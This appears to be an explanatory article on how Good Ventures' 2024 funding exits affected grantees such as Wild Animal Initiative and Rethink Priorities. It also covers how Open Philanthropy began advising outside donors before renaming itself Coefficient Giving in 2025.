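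| Grantee | Support from Open Philanthropy | When it was due to end | What the Navigation Fund planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About $2 million a year | June 2026 | About $1 million for the second half of 2026 |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program | A last grant of $200,000 in July 2024 | August 2025 | About $200,000 a year for a year and a half |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80 to 90 percent of its funding | End of 2025 | About one more year |
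| Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work | Amount not published | Not published | Support through 2026 |

Good Ventures' *New York University* (2024) describes the university's last grant as an exit grant for operating support. Wild Animal Initiative valued the university's program because it was the first academic program devoted to wild animal welfare and gave the young field some credibility.

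The Navigation Fund temporarily replaced most of the money for these groups. Its $1 million for Wild Animal Initiative equaled six months of Open Philanthropy's contribution, or three months of the organization's total spending. Wild Animal Initiative thought a renewal for 2027 was more likely than not, but a further renewal for 2028 was less likely than not. The decision about 2027 was not due until late 2026. The fund had not prioritized wild animals before Open Philanthropy's exit, whereas Open Philanthropy had been increasing its support since 2019.

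In its plans for 2025, Wild Animal Initiative cut funding for outside researchers from $2 million to $670,000, explaining that it might not be able to sustain the grants after Open Philanthropy left. The cut was equivalent to about seven to thirteen of its larger grants, which usually range from $100,000 to $200,000. The organization kept most of its own staff, and much of the loss fell on university scientists who had never dealt with Good Ventures. Its total budget target for 2025 was about $3.78 million.

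The exit also ended plans that no replacement grant covered. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy to increase its support for the university program and perhaps fund new work, such as a field trial of fertility control for city rats. The Navigation Fund did not plan any further wild animal grants before 2027. Wild Animal Initiative aimed to cover its whole budget without either funder by the end of 2027.

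The Shrimp Welfare Project was more exposed. If the Navigation Fund stopped its support and no other large donor appeared, the project would have to increase its remaining income five- to tenfold. Open Philanthropy had also made separate grants to scientists who study whether insects can suffer. The Arthropoda Foundation was formed to organize funding for them, but in late 2024 it had not yet replaced all the funding they had lost.

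### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities lost funding for its work on invertebrates and may have lost funding for its work on digital minds. The Navigation Fund committed to cover Rethink Priorities' insect welfare research, but the organization's other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding in November 2024. It worried most about later years, because several donors seemed interested for a year or two but had not promised anything longer.

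Rethink Priorities and Wild Animal Initiative give slightly different accounts. Rethink Priorities counted wild animal work among its funding losses. Wild Animal Initiative said that Rethink Priorities had received no money from Open Philanthropy for its wild animal program, so the exit did not affect that program directly. Both accounts can be true if most of the money went to work on invertebrates, the subject of the publications Rethink Priorities gave as examples.

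Rethink Priorities had found some new money for work on digital minds, but no long-term commitment. Good Ventures' change of mind in October 2025 made new grants possible, but a research team that had lost its funding more than a year earlier may have moved on to other work.

### Losses reported second-hand

Todd's article also named several organizations that he believed Good Ventures had stopped funding. He grouped them by his own categories rather than Good Ventures' and gave no amounts or dates for their losses. The evidence for these cases is therefore weaker than for Lightcone or Wild Animal Initiative, whose leaders described the loss themselves.

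One of these organizations was the Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning technology policy think tank. After the November 2024 election, the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had told the team some time earlier that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. The limits were fuzzy, and the post did not mention the foundation. In other fields, Open Philanthropy had recommended grants to groups with conservative or libertarian roots. A commenter in *Has your organisation lost funding* listed three grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and one in 2021 to a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union.

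According to lukeprog, such groups could still find money because the team regularly recommended right-of-center work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. Lukeprog thought the real shortage was of projects that looked likely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Habryka disagreed, arguing that outside donors turned down most of the grants referred to them, so losing access to Good Ventures still meant a large loss of funding. He argued that it also discouraged people from founding conservative groups, which would make good projects look scarce. He knew of one or two such projects that had found funding, but thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Lukeprog guessed that the team had considered these projects weak.

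This disagreement matters for the Foundation for American Innovation because losing funding would seriously hurt it only if other donors did not step in. Todd reported that one of its projects, an AI fellowship run by Sam Hammond, could host more fellows with more money, but this does not establish how much funding the foundation had lost. The October 2025 change may have made the foundation eligible for Good Ventures' money again.

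Non-trivial, which introduces high school students to important global problems, is a similar case. Todd put its funding gap at $1 million. The head of Leaf, another program for teenagers, separately described the policy behind the loss, writing that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants aimed at high school students or minors, and that this was partly why Leaf was short of money. Leaf's head knew of no funder that had stepped in for the whole field. The EA Infrastructure Fund, where Leaf's head also worked a few hours a week, was willing to consider such grants, but it could probably cover a small program more easily than a $1 million gap.

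Todd listed three other organizations with the rationality community: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills; and SPARC, a summer program for high school students. It is plausible that they lost funding, because Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community, but neither he nor Good Ventures named the three publicly. MIRI was still active in 2025, when it promoted a bestselling book on AI risk with Lightcone's help.

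A 2020 Open Philanthropy survey suggests that cost-effectiveness did not determine which of these groups lost support. Staff asked people doing promising work in areas such as AI safety what had helped them get there. They weighted each answer by how valuable they expected the person's work to be, then compared the results with what each program had cost. Lightcone later reported that SPARC cost $9 per point of impact, LessWrong $46, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours $88, and CFAR $273. The cheapest and most expensive of the five programs listed were both in the community that Good Ventures left. However, SPARC relied heavily on volunteers, and its figure did not include the value of their time. The survey was also only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered.

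### Groups without Good Ventures' money for other reasons

Some organizations went without Good Ventures money by choice, rather than because Good Ventures had stopped funding them. Todd estimated that more than 20 think tanks outside the United States worked on AI policy, and many of them did not want to appear influenced by an American funder. According to Habryka, the Alignment Research Center, a technical AI safety organization, had also avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of possible conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had funded it before and was willing to do so again.

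In other cases, Open Philanthropy's staff rejected projects on merit because they did not meet the funding bar. Todd's example was most work on agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. He thought the staff might be wrong about some of it. US law also prevents foundations from giving to political campaigns. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy, so it had no Open Philanthropy funding to lose in 2024.

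Two well-known AI safety organizations are harder to classify. The Center for AI Safety was not receiving money from Open Philanthropy, and METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, had not received any recently. Todd did not say whether they had asked for funding, but he listed both among the places where another donor might do a lot of good.

### The 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund round

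Todd based much of his article on his experience as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he helped decide how to distribute its money. In 2024 the fund planned to give $5 million to $15 million but allocated more than $19 million. Todd attributed the increase to the number of good projects that needed money.

He guessed that organizations in the excluded groups could recently reach only about 25 percent of the available philanthropic capital. Their income did not necessarily fall by three-quarters. If donors have $100 million for AI safety and $75 million of it is closed to an organization that needs only $5 million, the remaining $25 million can easily cover its needs, provided the other donors like its work. But organizations that Good Ventures still supports can also apply for that $25 million, so the excluded organization may have to compete with them for it.

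Todd estimated that this competition raised the funding bar for excluded organizations to between 1.5 and 3 times the usual level. If an eligible project needed to produce 100 units of benefit per $1 million, an excluded project would need to produce 150 to 300. A donor who funded an excluded project just below its bar could do more good than one who funded an eligible project just above the usual bar. Todd therefore argued that the exits had created unusually good opportunities for other donors.

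These figures are Todd's guesses, and he did not publish a calculation behind them. He wrote in a personal capacity, not for the fund or for Tallinn, and he was trying to encourage more giving. But he had just read and compared many applications, which few other people could do, and his main point fits what the grantees reported.

The larger round replaced only part of the missing money. The fund spent about $4 million more than the top of its target range, but Lightcone alone sought $3 million. Some of the money also went to organizations that Todd did not list as excluded. The fund gave $250,000 each to SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. The two largest grants in Todd's account were $1.6 million to the Center for AI Safety's political arm and $1.1 million to the center itself. The fund also published a list of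 the organizations that would have received more if it had distributed another $5 million or $10 million, though its recommenders had considered those choices less carefully.

Todd expected new donors to cover the worst gaps better within a couple of years, and gave the Navigation Fund as an early example. Until then, he thought smaller donors could help most by finding new organizations that needed less than $250,000, which a large funder might easily miss. Open Philanthropy could then support the successful ones as they grew. This would work for a new technical research group, but an organization that Good Ventures had excluded would still need another large donor.

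### Whether grantees had enough notice

One commenter under Berger's June 2024 post worried that Good Ventures was leaving too quickly. The commenter accepted that a funder could eventually stop supporting a cause, but thought Good Ventures owed organizations time to adjust because its earlier grants had encouraged them to hire and expand, especially when it was not leaving because of the quality of their work. The commenter compared the exits to mass layoffs, for which US employers must give more notice than for a single dismissal. People have more trouble finding new jobs when many others nearby lose similar jobs at the same time, and charities that lose the same donor at once have the same trouble replacing their funding.

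The terms for the animal welfare groups were better than this criticism suggests. Wild Animal Initiative had two years of payments left, the Shrimp Welfare Project had about a year and a half, and the New York University program had more than a year. Wild Animal Initiative wrote that this gave it "just enough time to not panic". It still had to plan cuts almost immediately, because spending at the old rate until the last payment would have left it with no savings and a budget it could not sustain.

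Lightcone had less room to adjust. It received its last two-year grant in 2023 and was close to running out of money by November 2024, though the FTX settlement and the mortgage also contributed. No public information shows how much notice the organizations on Todd's second-hand list received.

Secrecy made it harder to find replacement money. Neither Good Ventures nor the Navigation Fund published a list of the affected grantees. Wild Animal Initiative understood that at least one charity feared bad publicity from being associated with the rescue.

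The Navigation Fund's commitments to Wild Animal Initiative, the Shrimp Welfare Project and Rethink Priorities' insect work all ran only through the end of 2026. If it did not renew them, these organizations would again have to look for new donors at the same time, this time without the last payments from Open Philanthropy to support them during the search.

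## How Open Philanthropy began raising money from other donors

Open Philanthropy began looking for other donors at the same time as the grantees that had lost Good Ventures' money. Its staff had long planned to advise other donors once they could find enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and by June 2024 they were close. When Berger announced the exits, he wrote that the news had "accelerated our timeline" for advising other philanthropists. In the same post, he advertised for someone to run partnerships and invited philanthropists who wanted advice on giving more than $1 million a year in new areas to get in touch.

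The exits made the plan more urgent because the staff now had grants that they thought worthwhile but could not recommend to their main funder. Berger also expected other donors to steady the fields that Good Ventures still supported. A group with several funders can more easily survive losing one, and Good Ventures would need to spend less time and energy on a field if it were not so much larger than the other funders. Good Ventures had blamed the exits mainly on its leaders' lack of time, so new donors might make further exits less likely.

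But the work had begun before June. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund*, Open Philanthropy had written in March 2024 that it was exploring more work with other donors, and its first pooled fund opened in September, only three months after the exits. In a job notice from early 2025, Open Philanthropy also wrote that a growing number of philanthropists had asked it for advice since ChatGPT's launch in 2022 on what to fund to reduce the risks from AI.

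### The partnerships team

Liz Givens became Open Philanthropy's first director of partnerships in December 2024, after two decades of building fundraising teams and working with philanthropists. Until then, program officers had advised other donors alongside their own grantmaking. Coefficient Giving reports that the partnerships team grew from two people to ten during 2025. By 2026 it had about a dozen members in three groups, according to Coefficient Giving's job notice *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*.

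Donors pay nothing for the team's help. According to Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us*, they can join a pooled fund or ask for a "menu" of grants. Those who have not chosen a cause can take a "learning journey", which may be a reading list or several months of meetings with staff and outside experts. The team also helps with practical matters, such as choosing a legal vehicle for the money, checking grantees and handling paperwork.

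In March 2025 Open Philanthropy typically advised people who wanted recommendations for at least $1 million a year, but by that autumn it was inviting donors who gave $250,000. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), Givens described the typical partner as an individual with large ambitions who did not necessarily want to build a foundation or hire a big team. Tuna said most of the partners, across all causes, were not part of the effective altruism community. If that is also true of those who fund AI safety, their money is less likely to disappear in another crisis like the collapse of FTX.

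### How a pooled fund works

The Lead Exposure Action Fund pays for work against lead poisoning in poorer countries, which had been getting only about $15 million a year from philanthropists. Open Philanthropy had started its own lead program in October 2023, building on grants GiveWell had recommended. Lucinda Southworth, a donor who was also interested in lead, then suggested a pooled fund.

The staff wrote a plan for the fund and recruited other donors, including the Gates Foundation and the ELMA Foundation. By the launch in September 2024, the partners had committed $104 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *LEAF — Lead Exposure Reduction*, Good Ventures gave $20 million of this over four years, and the others gave more than $80 million. The total from twelve partners later passed $125 million.

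Once the donors had committed their money, Open Philanthropy's staff chose the grants. The team of five that ran the fund had committed more than $20 million by its public launch and planned to allocate the rest by the end of 2027. One grantee, Pure Earth, used part of its grant to improve battery recycling in Indonesia. A charity can apply once to the fund instead of approaching several foundations, and it can get an answer sooner because the program officers do not have to persuade each donor separately. The donors also share the cost of expertise. Anna McKelvey, who gives through the Alpha Epsilon Fund, another of the partners, said she and her husband prefer such collaborations because they "don't have to reinvent any wheels".

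The fund made work on lead less dependent on Good Ventures, which had been one of the largest funders in the field but supplied about 19 percent of the fund's opening $104 million. This reduced source concentration, the degree to which a field's money comes from a few donors. But one team chose all the fund's grants, and the fund was large enough to roughly double philanthropic spending on lead in poorer countries. Adviser concentration, the degree to which a few organizations choose or recommend a field's grants, therefore stayed high and may have increased.

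In 2025 Open Philanthropy launched the $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund on the same model, to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. Donors could also add money to an existing program without setting up a new fund, as the Livelihood Impact Fund did for the program on economic growth in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy found this approach quicker to arrange but less likely to raise large sums.

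### How advised giving works

In AI safety, Open Philanthropy usually left the final choice to the donor. It explained this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an essay it published in October 2025, a few weeks before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

Suppose a software founder wants to give $1 million a year to AI safety. The partnerships staff first ask about the founder's goals, preferences and limits. They then consult a database of projects that need a wider range of funders, which they rank by cost-effectiveness, urgency and the value of adding another donor. The founder gets a short description of each suitable project, perhaps as part of a quarterly or yearly portfolio, and can ask questions. The founder then accepts or rejects each grant, and the staff later report on what the money achieved. Their aim is to direct the founder's money to the projects themselves,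 and not to raise it for Coefficient Giving's own funds, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, a job notice from 2026. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, the part of the organization that covers AI safety and biosecurity.)

| Step | Pooled fund | Advised giving |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cause | Staff and donors agree on one cause | The donor describes interests and limits |
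| Committing money | Donors commit before they know most of the grants | The donor can wait to see each proposal |
| Choosing grants | Staff decide | The donor decides, using the staff's recommendations |
| Paying grantees | The fund makes one grant from everyone's money | Each donor makes a separate grant |

Advised giving takes more work per dollar, because staff must match each project to a donor and explain it. Open Philanthropy thought this was worthwhile in AI safety because who funds a policy group affects what it can achieve. A conservative think tank benefits from visibly conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. A pooled fund would lose this advantage, since every grant would contain money from all its donors, including Good Ventures.

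The argument is weaker for technical research. A laboratory that studies how to detect deception in AI systems has little need for a donor of a particular nationality or political party. Donors could also pool their money for AI safety elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy offered to introduce them to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and to Longview Philanthropy, an adviser that runs several funds. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview offers people who give more than $100,000 access to its private Frontier AI Fund. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it also opened its own AI program to outside donors as a fund, so advised giving was no longer the only option it offered them.

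A donor who makes the final choice still relies partly on the adviser's judgment. The founder in the example can reject any project on the list but may never hear about projects the staff left off. Twenty donors who choose from the same adviser's lists reduce a field's source concentration much more than its adviser concentration.

### How an outside dollar can bring in another

Many of Open Philanthropy's leading AI safety grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source. This limited how much Good Ventures could give them, even when it was willing to give more.

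Suppose a think tank has a $3 million plan and will take no more than half of its income from Good Ventures. It has raised $1 million from other donors, and Good Ventures is willing to pay the remaining $2 million. Because of the cap, Good Ventures can give only $1 million, which leaves the think tank $1 million short. If a new donor then gives $500,000, Good Ventures can give another $500,000 without exceeding the cap, and the plan is fully funded.

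If a grantee limits one donor to a share c of its income, each extra dollar from other donors lets that donor give up to c / (1 − c) dollars more. That is $1 with a cap of 50 percent, about 67 cents with a cap of 40 percent, and 50 cents with a cap of one-third. Coefficient Giving's essay gives the usual figure as roughly $1, which implies caps close to 50 percent. Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal matches, in which it promised a dollar for every dollar a grantee raised elsewhere.

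This is the reverse of the problem GiveWell described in 2015, in which a large funder that filled every remaining gap would make other people's donations pointless. Under a cap, an outside donation brings in the large funder's money instead of replacing it. But this works only while the cap limits what Good Ventures gives. Once the think tank in the example has its $3 million, another outside dollar brings in nothing more from Good Ventures unless the think tank can use a larger budget. A grantee that gets 80 percent of its income from Good Ventures, as Todd said many did, is already far above such a cap. To reach 50 percent without giving up any of Good Ventures' money, it would have to quadruple its other income.

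Outside donations to one field can also displace Good Ventures' money. If a donor gives $10 million to AI safety on Open Philanthropy's advice, and the staff respond by moving $10 million of Good Ventures' money from AI safety to malaria, total AI safety funding does not increase and the donor has in effect paid for malaria work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in March 2025 that it had no clear principles for handling this risk, apart from telling donors about it and about the safeguards in their case.

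### Whether outside grants were two to five times better

In the October essay, Open Philanthropy also claimed that it could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding means the least valuable dollars that Good Ventures would still spend in the field. The claim does not mean that the grants offered to outside donors were better than Good Ventures' average grant.

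Open Philanthropy gave four reasons for the difference but no calculation. One is that Good Ventures declined to fund some outstanding projects, such as those of some conservative groups working on AI policy. This could make the difference large, because a very good project may go unfunded if the largest donor won't consider it. The value of having varied funders, which includes the implicit matches, could also make the difference large.

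The other two reasons explain less about why an outside donor's dollar would do more than one of Good Ventures'. Open Philanthropy argued that new donors could correct its blind spots, and gave a good example. It had been slow to expand technical AI safety research, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some. But a donor who chooses from Open Philanthropy's recommendations will mostly share its blind spots. Open Philanthropy also argued that AI safety as a whole had too little money, and estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to efforts to limit climate change. That shortage makes extra money valuable whoever gives it, so it cannot by itself explain why outside money would do more.

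Matching alone cannot justify the claim either, because the dollar that Good Ventures adds to a capped grantee would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grants produce 100 units per $1 million and the think tank produces 150. An outside donation of $1 million then produces 150 units directly. It also allows Good Ventures to move $1 million from a grant worth 100 units to one worth 150, which adds 50 more. The total is 200 units, twice what $1 million of Good Ventures' marginal grants produces. If the think tank produced only 100 units per $1 million, the match would add nothing. It would have to produce 300 for the outside donation to do five times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

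The lower end of Open Philanthropy's range is therefore quite plausible, because a project only one and a half times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants could reach it with a dollar-for-dollar match. In December 2024, Todd had similarly guessed that the funding bar for organizations Good Ventures excluded was 1.5 to 3 times the usual level. The upper end requires either a much better project or some large benefit from the donor's identity.

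These numbers are all estimates rather than measurements. Coefficient Giving says that some goals, such as reducing the risk of a bioterrorism catastrophe, are so hard to measure that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is not very useful, so its staff rely more on ranking projects against each other. The same difficulty applies to most AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy was also trying to attract donors when it made the claim. Any advantage should shrink as new donors fund the best neglected projects or as Good Ventures widens its own scope. Good Ventures had already done so the day before the essay appeared.

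### How much came in, and how much went to AI safety

Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through Open Philanthropy's funds or on its advice in 2024. By the time Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, the total for 2025 was more than twice as large.

The organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far. Berger wrote in his March 2026 letter that over $200 million of that came from outside donors, while Coefficient Giving's posting for the advisory job gives over $250 million, alongside over $900 million from Good Ventures. By either figure, outside donors supplied roughly a fifth of the money, up from about 15 percent in 2024. Coefficient Giving hopes eventually to direct more than $1 billion a year from outside donors.

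Outside donors gave more than $300 million over the two years before the renaming, mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The lead exposure fund probably accounted for much of the 2024 total, since Good Ventures' partners had committed more than $80 million to it by September. AI safety shared the remainder, less than half of the two-year total, with farm animal welfare, biosecurity, economic growth and other causes.

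According to its job notice of early 2025, Open Philanthropy had helped individual philanthropists give more than $20 million over the previous year to reduce global catastrophic risks, without any full-time partnerships staff for that work. This is the closest published figure for AI safety, but it includes biosecurity, so the amount for AI safety may have been lower. The organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), so the outside donations were equal to about an eighth of that.

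Open Philanthropy wanted the person it was hiring to double the $20 million. If that happened in 2025, outside donors gave about $40 million for catastrophic risks. But the organization's AI safety commitments also doubled that year, to $351 million, so the outside donations would still have equaled only about a ninth of them. Even with more donors giving more money, Good Ventures would have remained as dominant among the donors the organization served. Outside giving may have grown faster, however. By October 2025 the team was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety.

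Outsiders cannot check these amounts grant by grant. Open Philanthropy generally excluded from its public database the grants it advised other donors to make, because it did not want to take credit for them or have them confused with Good Ventures' grants. Anyone using the database to study AI safety funding would therefore miss much of the money meant to make the field less dependent on Good Ventures.

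According to Coefficient Giving, by spring 2026 its catastrophic-risk team was working closely with more than two dozen donors and expected to advise on hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding a year. But the organization's own AI safety commitments were also growing quickly, reaching $352 million in August 2026 alone, and were on track to pass $1 billion for the year. Even $300 million a year from outside donors would be less than a third of that total.

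### Whether a new large donor should use Open Philanthropy

Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy could give a new donor independent advice. In the June 2024 discussion of the exits, he argued that outsiders blamed Moskovitz for whatever Open Philanthropy supported and would not track which donor had paid for which grant, so a controversial grant made with someone else's money could still hurt Good Ventures. Knowing this, staff might avoid recommending such grants, even to a donor who wanted them.

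He accepted that Open Philanthropy had a great deal of knowledge and skill. For a donor with more than about $200 million, he proposed that some of its staff leave and set up a new organization. They could still share research with their former colleagues, but the donor could be confident that their advice did not depend on Moskovitz's preferences.

Moskovitz replied that the existence of a separate foundation, FTX's, had not protected his reputation. He wanted Open Philanthropy to stop being synonymous with Good Ventures, and he thought other donors would bring this about. He wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other money, "not from structural control". He described his vote on the board as non-controlling, and offered to leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote. As far as he knew, he did not interfere with Open Philanthropy's other existing donors. He was also happy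 for donors to use other organizations.

Habryka was somewhat relieved by this answer but still thought new donors were unlikely to trust Open Philanthropy enough. Another commenter was more hopeful, guessing that many think tanks had started with one funder and later built a separate reputation while advising many. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy could do the same if it had time.

Later events give Moskovitz's argument some support. Open Philanthropy recommended right-of-center AI policy projects to other donors while Good Ventures was unwilling to fund them, and in October 2025 it publicly advertised that such projects existed. This suggests that it didn't hide every grant its main donor disliked. But Good Ventures had merely declined to fund these projects. Habryka was more worried about projects that could embarrass Moskovitz no matter who paid for them, and the staff might drop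 those before any donor saw them.

Habryka expanded on the argument in a later podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand. He said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, in his account, a project had to be good and also pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not communicate with Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

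How much each new donor gives matters more to this dispute than how many donors there are. Suppose Open Philanthropy directs $1 billion a year, with $800 million from Good Ventures and $4 million from each of 50 other donors. Offending one of the 50 would lose the staff 0.4 percent of the money, while offending Good Ventures would lose them 80 percent. The small donors can pay for grants that Good Ventures refuses, but the staff would still have to care what Good Ventures thinks. Changing that would take at least one other donor with a comparable fortune, and Habryka was advising such donors to go elsewhere. A donor who ignored his advice would also have to join while Good Ventures was still dominant and trust that the balance would change later.

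By 2026 Coefficient Giving had partly accepted the case for separate institutions. When it advertised for a director of its new advisory practice, it wrote that success could include helping donors choose causes and hire staff for their own foundations instead of working with Coefficient Giving long term. Such a foundation could reject Coefficient Giving's advice without losing funding, though Coefficient Giving might have helped choose its initial staff and priorities.

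Good Ventures could also have created and endowed an independent grantmaker, an idea Moskovitz had once proposed and his team had discouraged. In the version commenters discussed, Good Ventures would make one large payment to a legally separate organization, which could spend the money quickly and close, pay out only a legal minimum each year, or do something in between. At a 5 percent return after inflation, $200 million would fund about $10 million in grants a year indefinitely, or about $26 million a year for ten years.

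An endowment would not bring new money into AI safety, because the money would still come from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures could not take the money back if it later lost confidence in a field or community, and the new organization's staff could make grants without its approval. Habryka wrote that he had argued for an endowment many times over the years and believed it was now too late. Outside donors who give through Coefficient Giving add new money, but they leave much of the grant selection to Coefficient Giving's own staff.

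## What changed when it became Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, opened all its grant programs to other donors and began calling the programs funds. It had been working with outside donors for more than a year, and most of the legal structure for this was already in place. The name and the offer to donors therefore changed much more than control of the organization did.

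### The new name

For most of its history the organization had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Many outsiders thought the two were the same, and the organization's leaders wanted a name that made it clear other donors could join. They also wanted to avoid confusion with other groups. According to Coefficient Giving's explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, some journalists had come to meetings believing that the staff worked for OpenAI, and some potential grantees had mistaken the organization for the Open Society Foundations.

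The word "open" no longer suited the organization very well either. In 2014 it referred partly to unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and even wrote candidly about the possible drawbacks of new hires, but they gave up much of this as the organization grew.

In February 2025 the leaders debated whether to change the name or only refresh the website. They decided to keep the old name unless they found one they loved. They hired a naming agency, which proposed Coefficient Giving. In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it. The leaders also liked that "co" suggested collaboration and "efficient" suggested cost-effectiveness. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Berger made the final decision.

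Berger told Vox that "there's not a problem that it's trying to solve", in an interview republished by QOSHE as *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). He described the change as a return to the plan of helping many donors. That was the original plan, but he didn't mention the exits. In June 2024 he had written that the exits had sped up the work with other donors, and in the announcement he shared, reliance on one funder was called a structural risk.

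The AI program had changed its own name a month earlier, from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving explained in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that some people had wrongly thought it opposed AI development in general. Most of the program's grants would still aim to prevent catastrophes, but the new name left room for work on AI's largest possible benefits. The staff did not drop any area or change how they judged grants.

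### Programs became funds

Before the renaming, a program such as farm animal welfare was an internal division with a budget. Coefficient Giving turned every focus area into a fund that other donors can also pay into, a model already used by the Lead Exposure Action Fund and the Abundance and Growth Fund. It gave each fund a page with featured grants and the names of contributors who agreed to be listed. The featured grants replaced a single database shared by all the programs, which makes it harder to compare the organization's spending across causes in one place.

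The organization invited anyone who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, though Berger said there was no firm minimum, according to an Associated Press report in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He most wanted to advise major donors who would support complicated or hard-to-explain work, and he said his staff would be "a little bit more opinionated" than other philanthropic consultants about where donations do the most good.

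Donors could now give to a single fund without supporting the whole organization, which weakened the staff's control over the balance between causes. If a new donor gives $50 million to the AI fund and nothing to animal welfare, the overall split shifts toward AI unless Good Ventures moves its own money the other way. Coefficient Giving accepted that the split might differ from the one its staff would have chosen.

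Coefficient Giving also divided up the work of its former capacity-building program, which had trained people to work on AI safety but had also funded the effective altruism community and work on other catastrophic risks. This work was split between the AI fund and a new Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which supports the community grants. Donors can now fund training for AI safety researchers without also funding effective altruism conferences, though the same team continued to handle both sets of grants.

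### Boards and legal entities

The legal entities also took new names. Open Philanthropy's governance page from four days before the renaming and Coefficient Giving's later version of that page, *Our Structure*, list closely matching names and roles.

| Before | After | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy LLC | Coefficient Giving LLC | Employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants |
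| Open Philanthropy 501(c)(3) | Coefficient Giving Research | Employs most of the research staff |
| Open Philanthropy Advisors | Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | Public charity that makes grants; it housed the pooled funds before the renaming |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Social welfare organization that makes grants |
| Good Ventures Foundation | Good Ventures Foundation | The couple's foundation, which makes grants |

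Open Philanthropy Advisors was the most important addition for outside donors, because it gave the organization its own public charity to hold money from several donors. InfluenceWatch, a critical website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, reports that Tuna formed it at the end of 2024, almost a year before the renaming. If that date is right, the lead-exposure fund's first grants probably went through another entity, because the fund opened a few months before the charity existed. InfluenceWatch also objected that the renaming announcement did not mention the new charity. The omission made the structure harder to follow, but the organization had not hidden the charity. Its governance page described it and named the two funds it housed.

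The boards hardly changed with the name. Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger stayed on both the company's board and the research nonprofit's, and Tuna chaired both. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, stayed on the company's board, and Rakesh Mehta replaced Divesh Makan on the nonprofit's.

A more important change, to the size of the boards, had happened earlier. Each board once had five members, so the other three could outvote Tuna and Moskovitz, who are married. By November 2025 each had four. If decisions require a majority and each member has one vote, the couple can now block any decision by voting together, but they need a third vote to pass one. In June 2024 Moskovitz offered to leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote, but neither had happened by the time of the renaming.

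The other two members of the company's board have ties to the organization. Berger runs it, and Hassenfeld runs GiveWell, one of its largest grantees, where Tuna is also on the board. Hassenfeld has no obvious stake in AI grants, but neither he nor Berger represents the new donors, and Coefficient Giving did not announce a board seat for any of those donors.

Before the renaming, the organization stated on its governance page that Tuna and Moskovitz accounted for most of its grantmaking and covered its operating costs. The later page contains neither statement. This is only weak evidence of a change in who pays the staff, because the organization also cut other details from the page.

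### A dollar from Good Ventures and a dollar from someone else

Suppose a research institute wants $1 million to study how AI companies should report accidents. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, a call for AI governance projects, gives the clearest account of the steps its proposal would go through. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* records that the AI fund later took over this call. The institute first spends up to an hour on a short form. If the staff are interested, it writes a full proposal, which takes two to six hours, and then a staff member investigates.

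A proposal has to pass this stage no matter who eventually funds it. In October 2024, the staff raised the standard for inviting full proposals because so many people had applied, and warned that they would reject some applications they would previously have pursued. Money from another donor would not have helped a project that the staff had no time to investigate.

When Good Ventures funds a grant, staff still send a formal recommendation to the foundation or to the couple's donor-advised fund. Good Ventures sets most of its funding limits in advance, as it did with right-of-center AI policy, and it kept the right to do so after the renaming.

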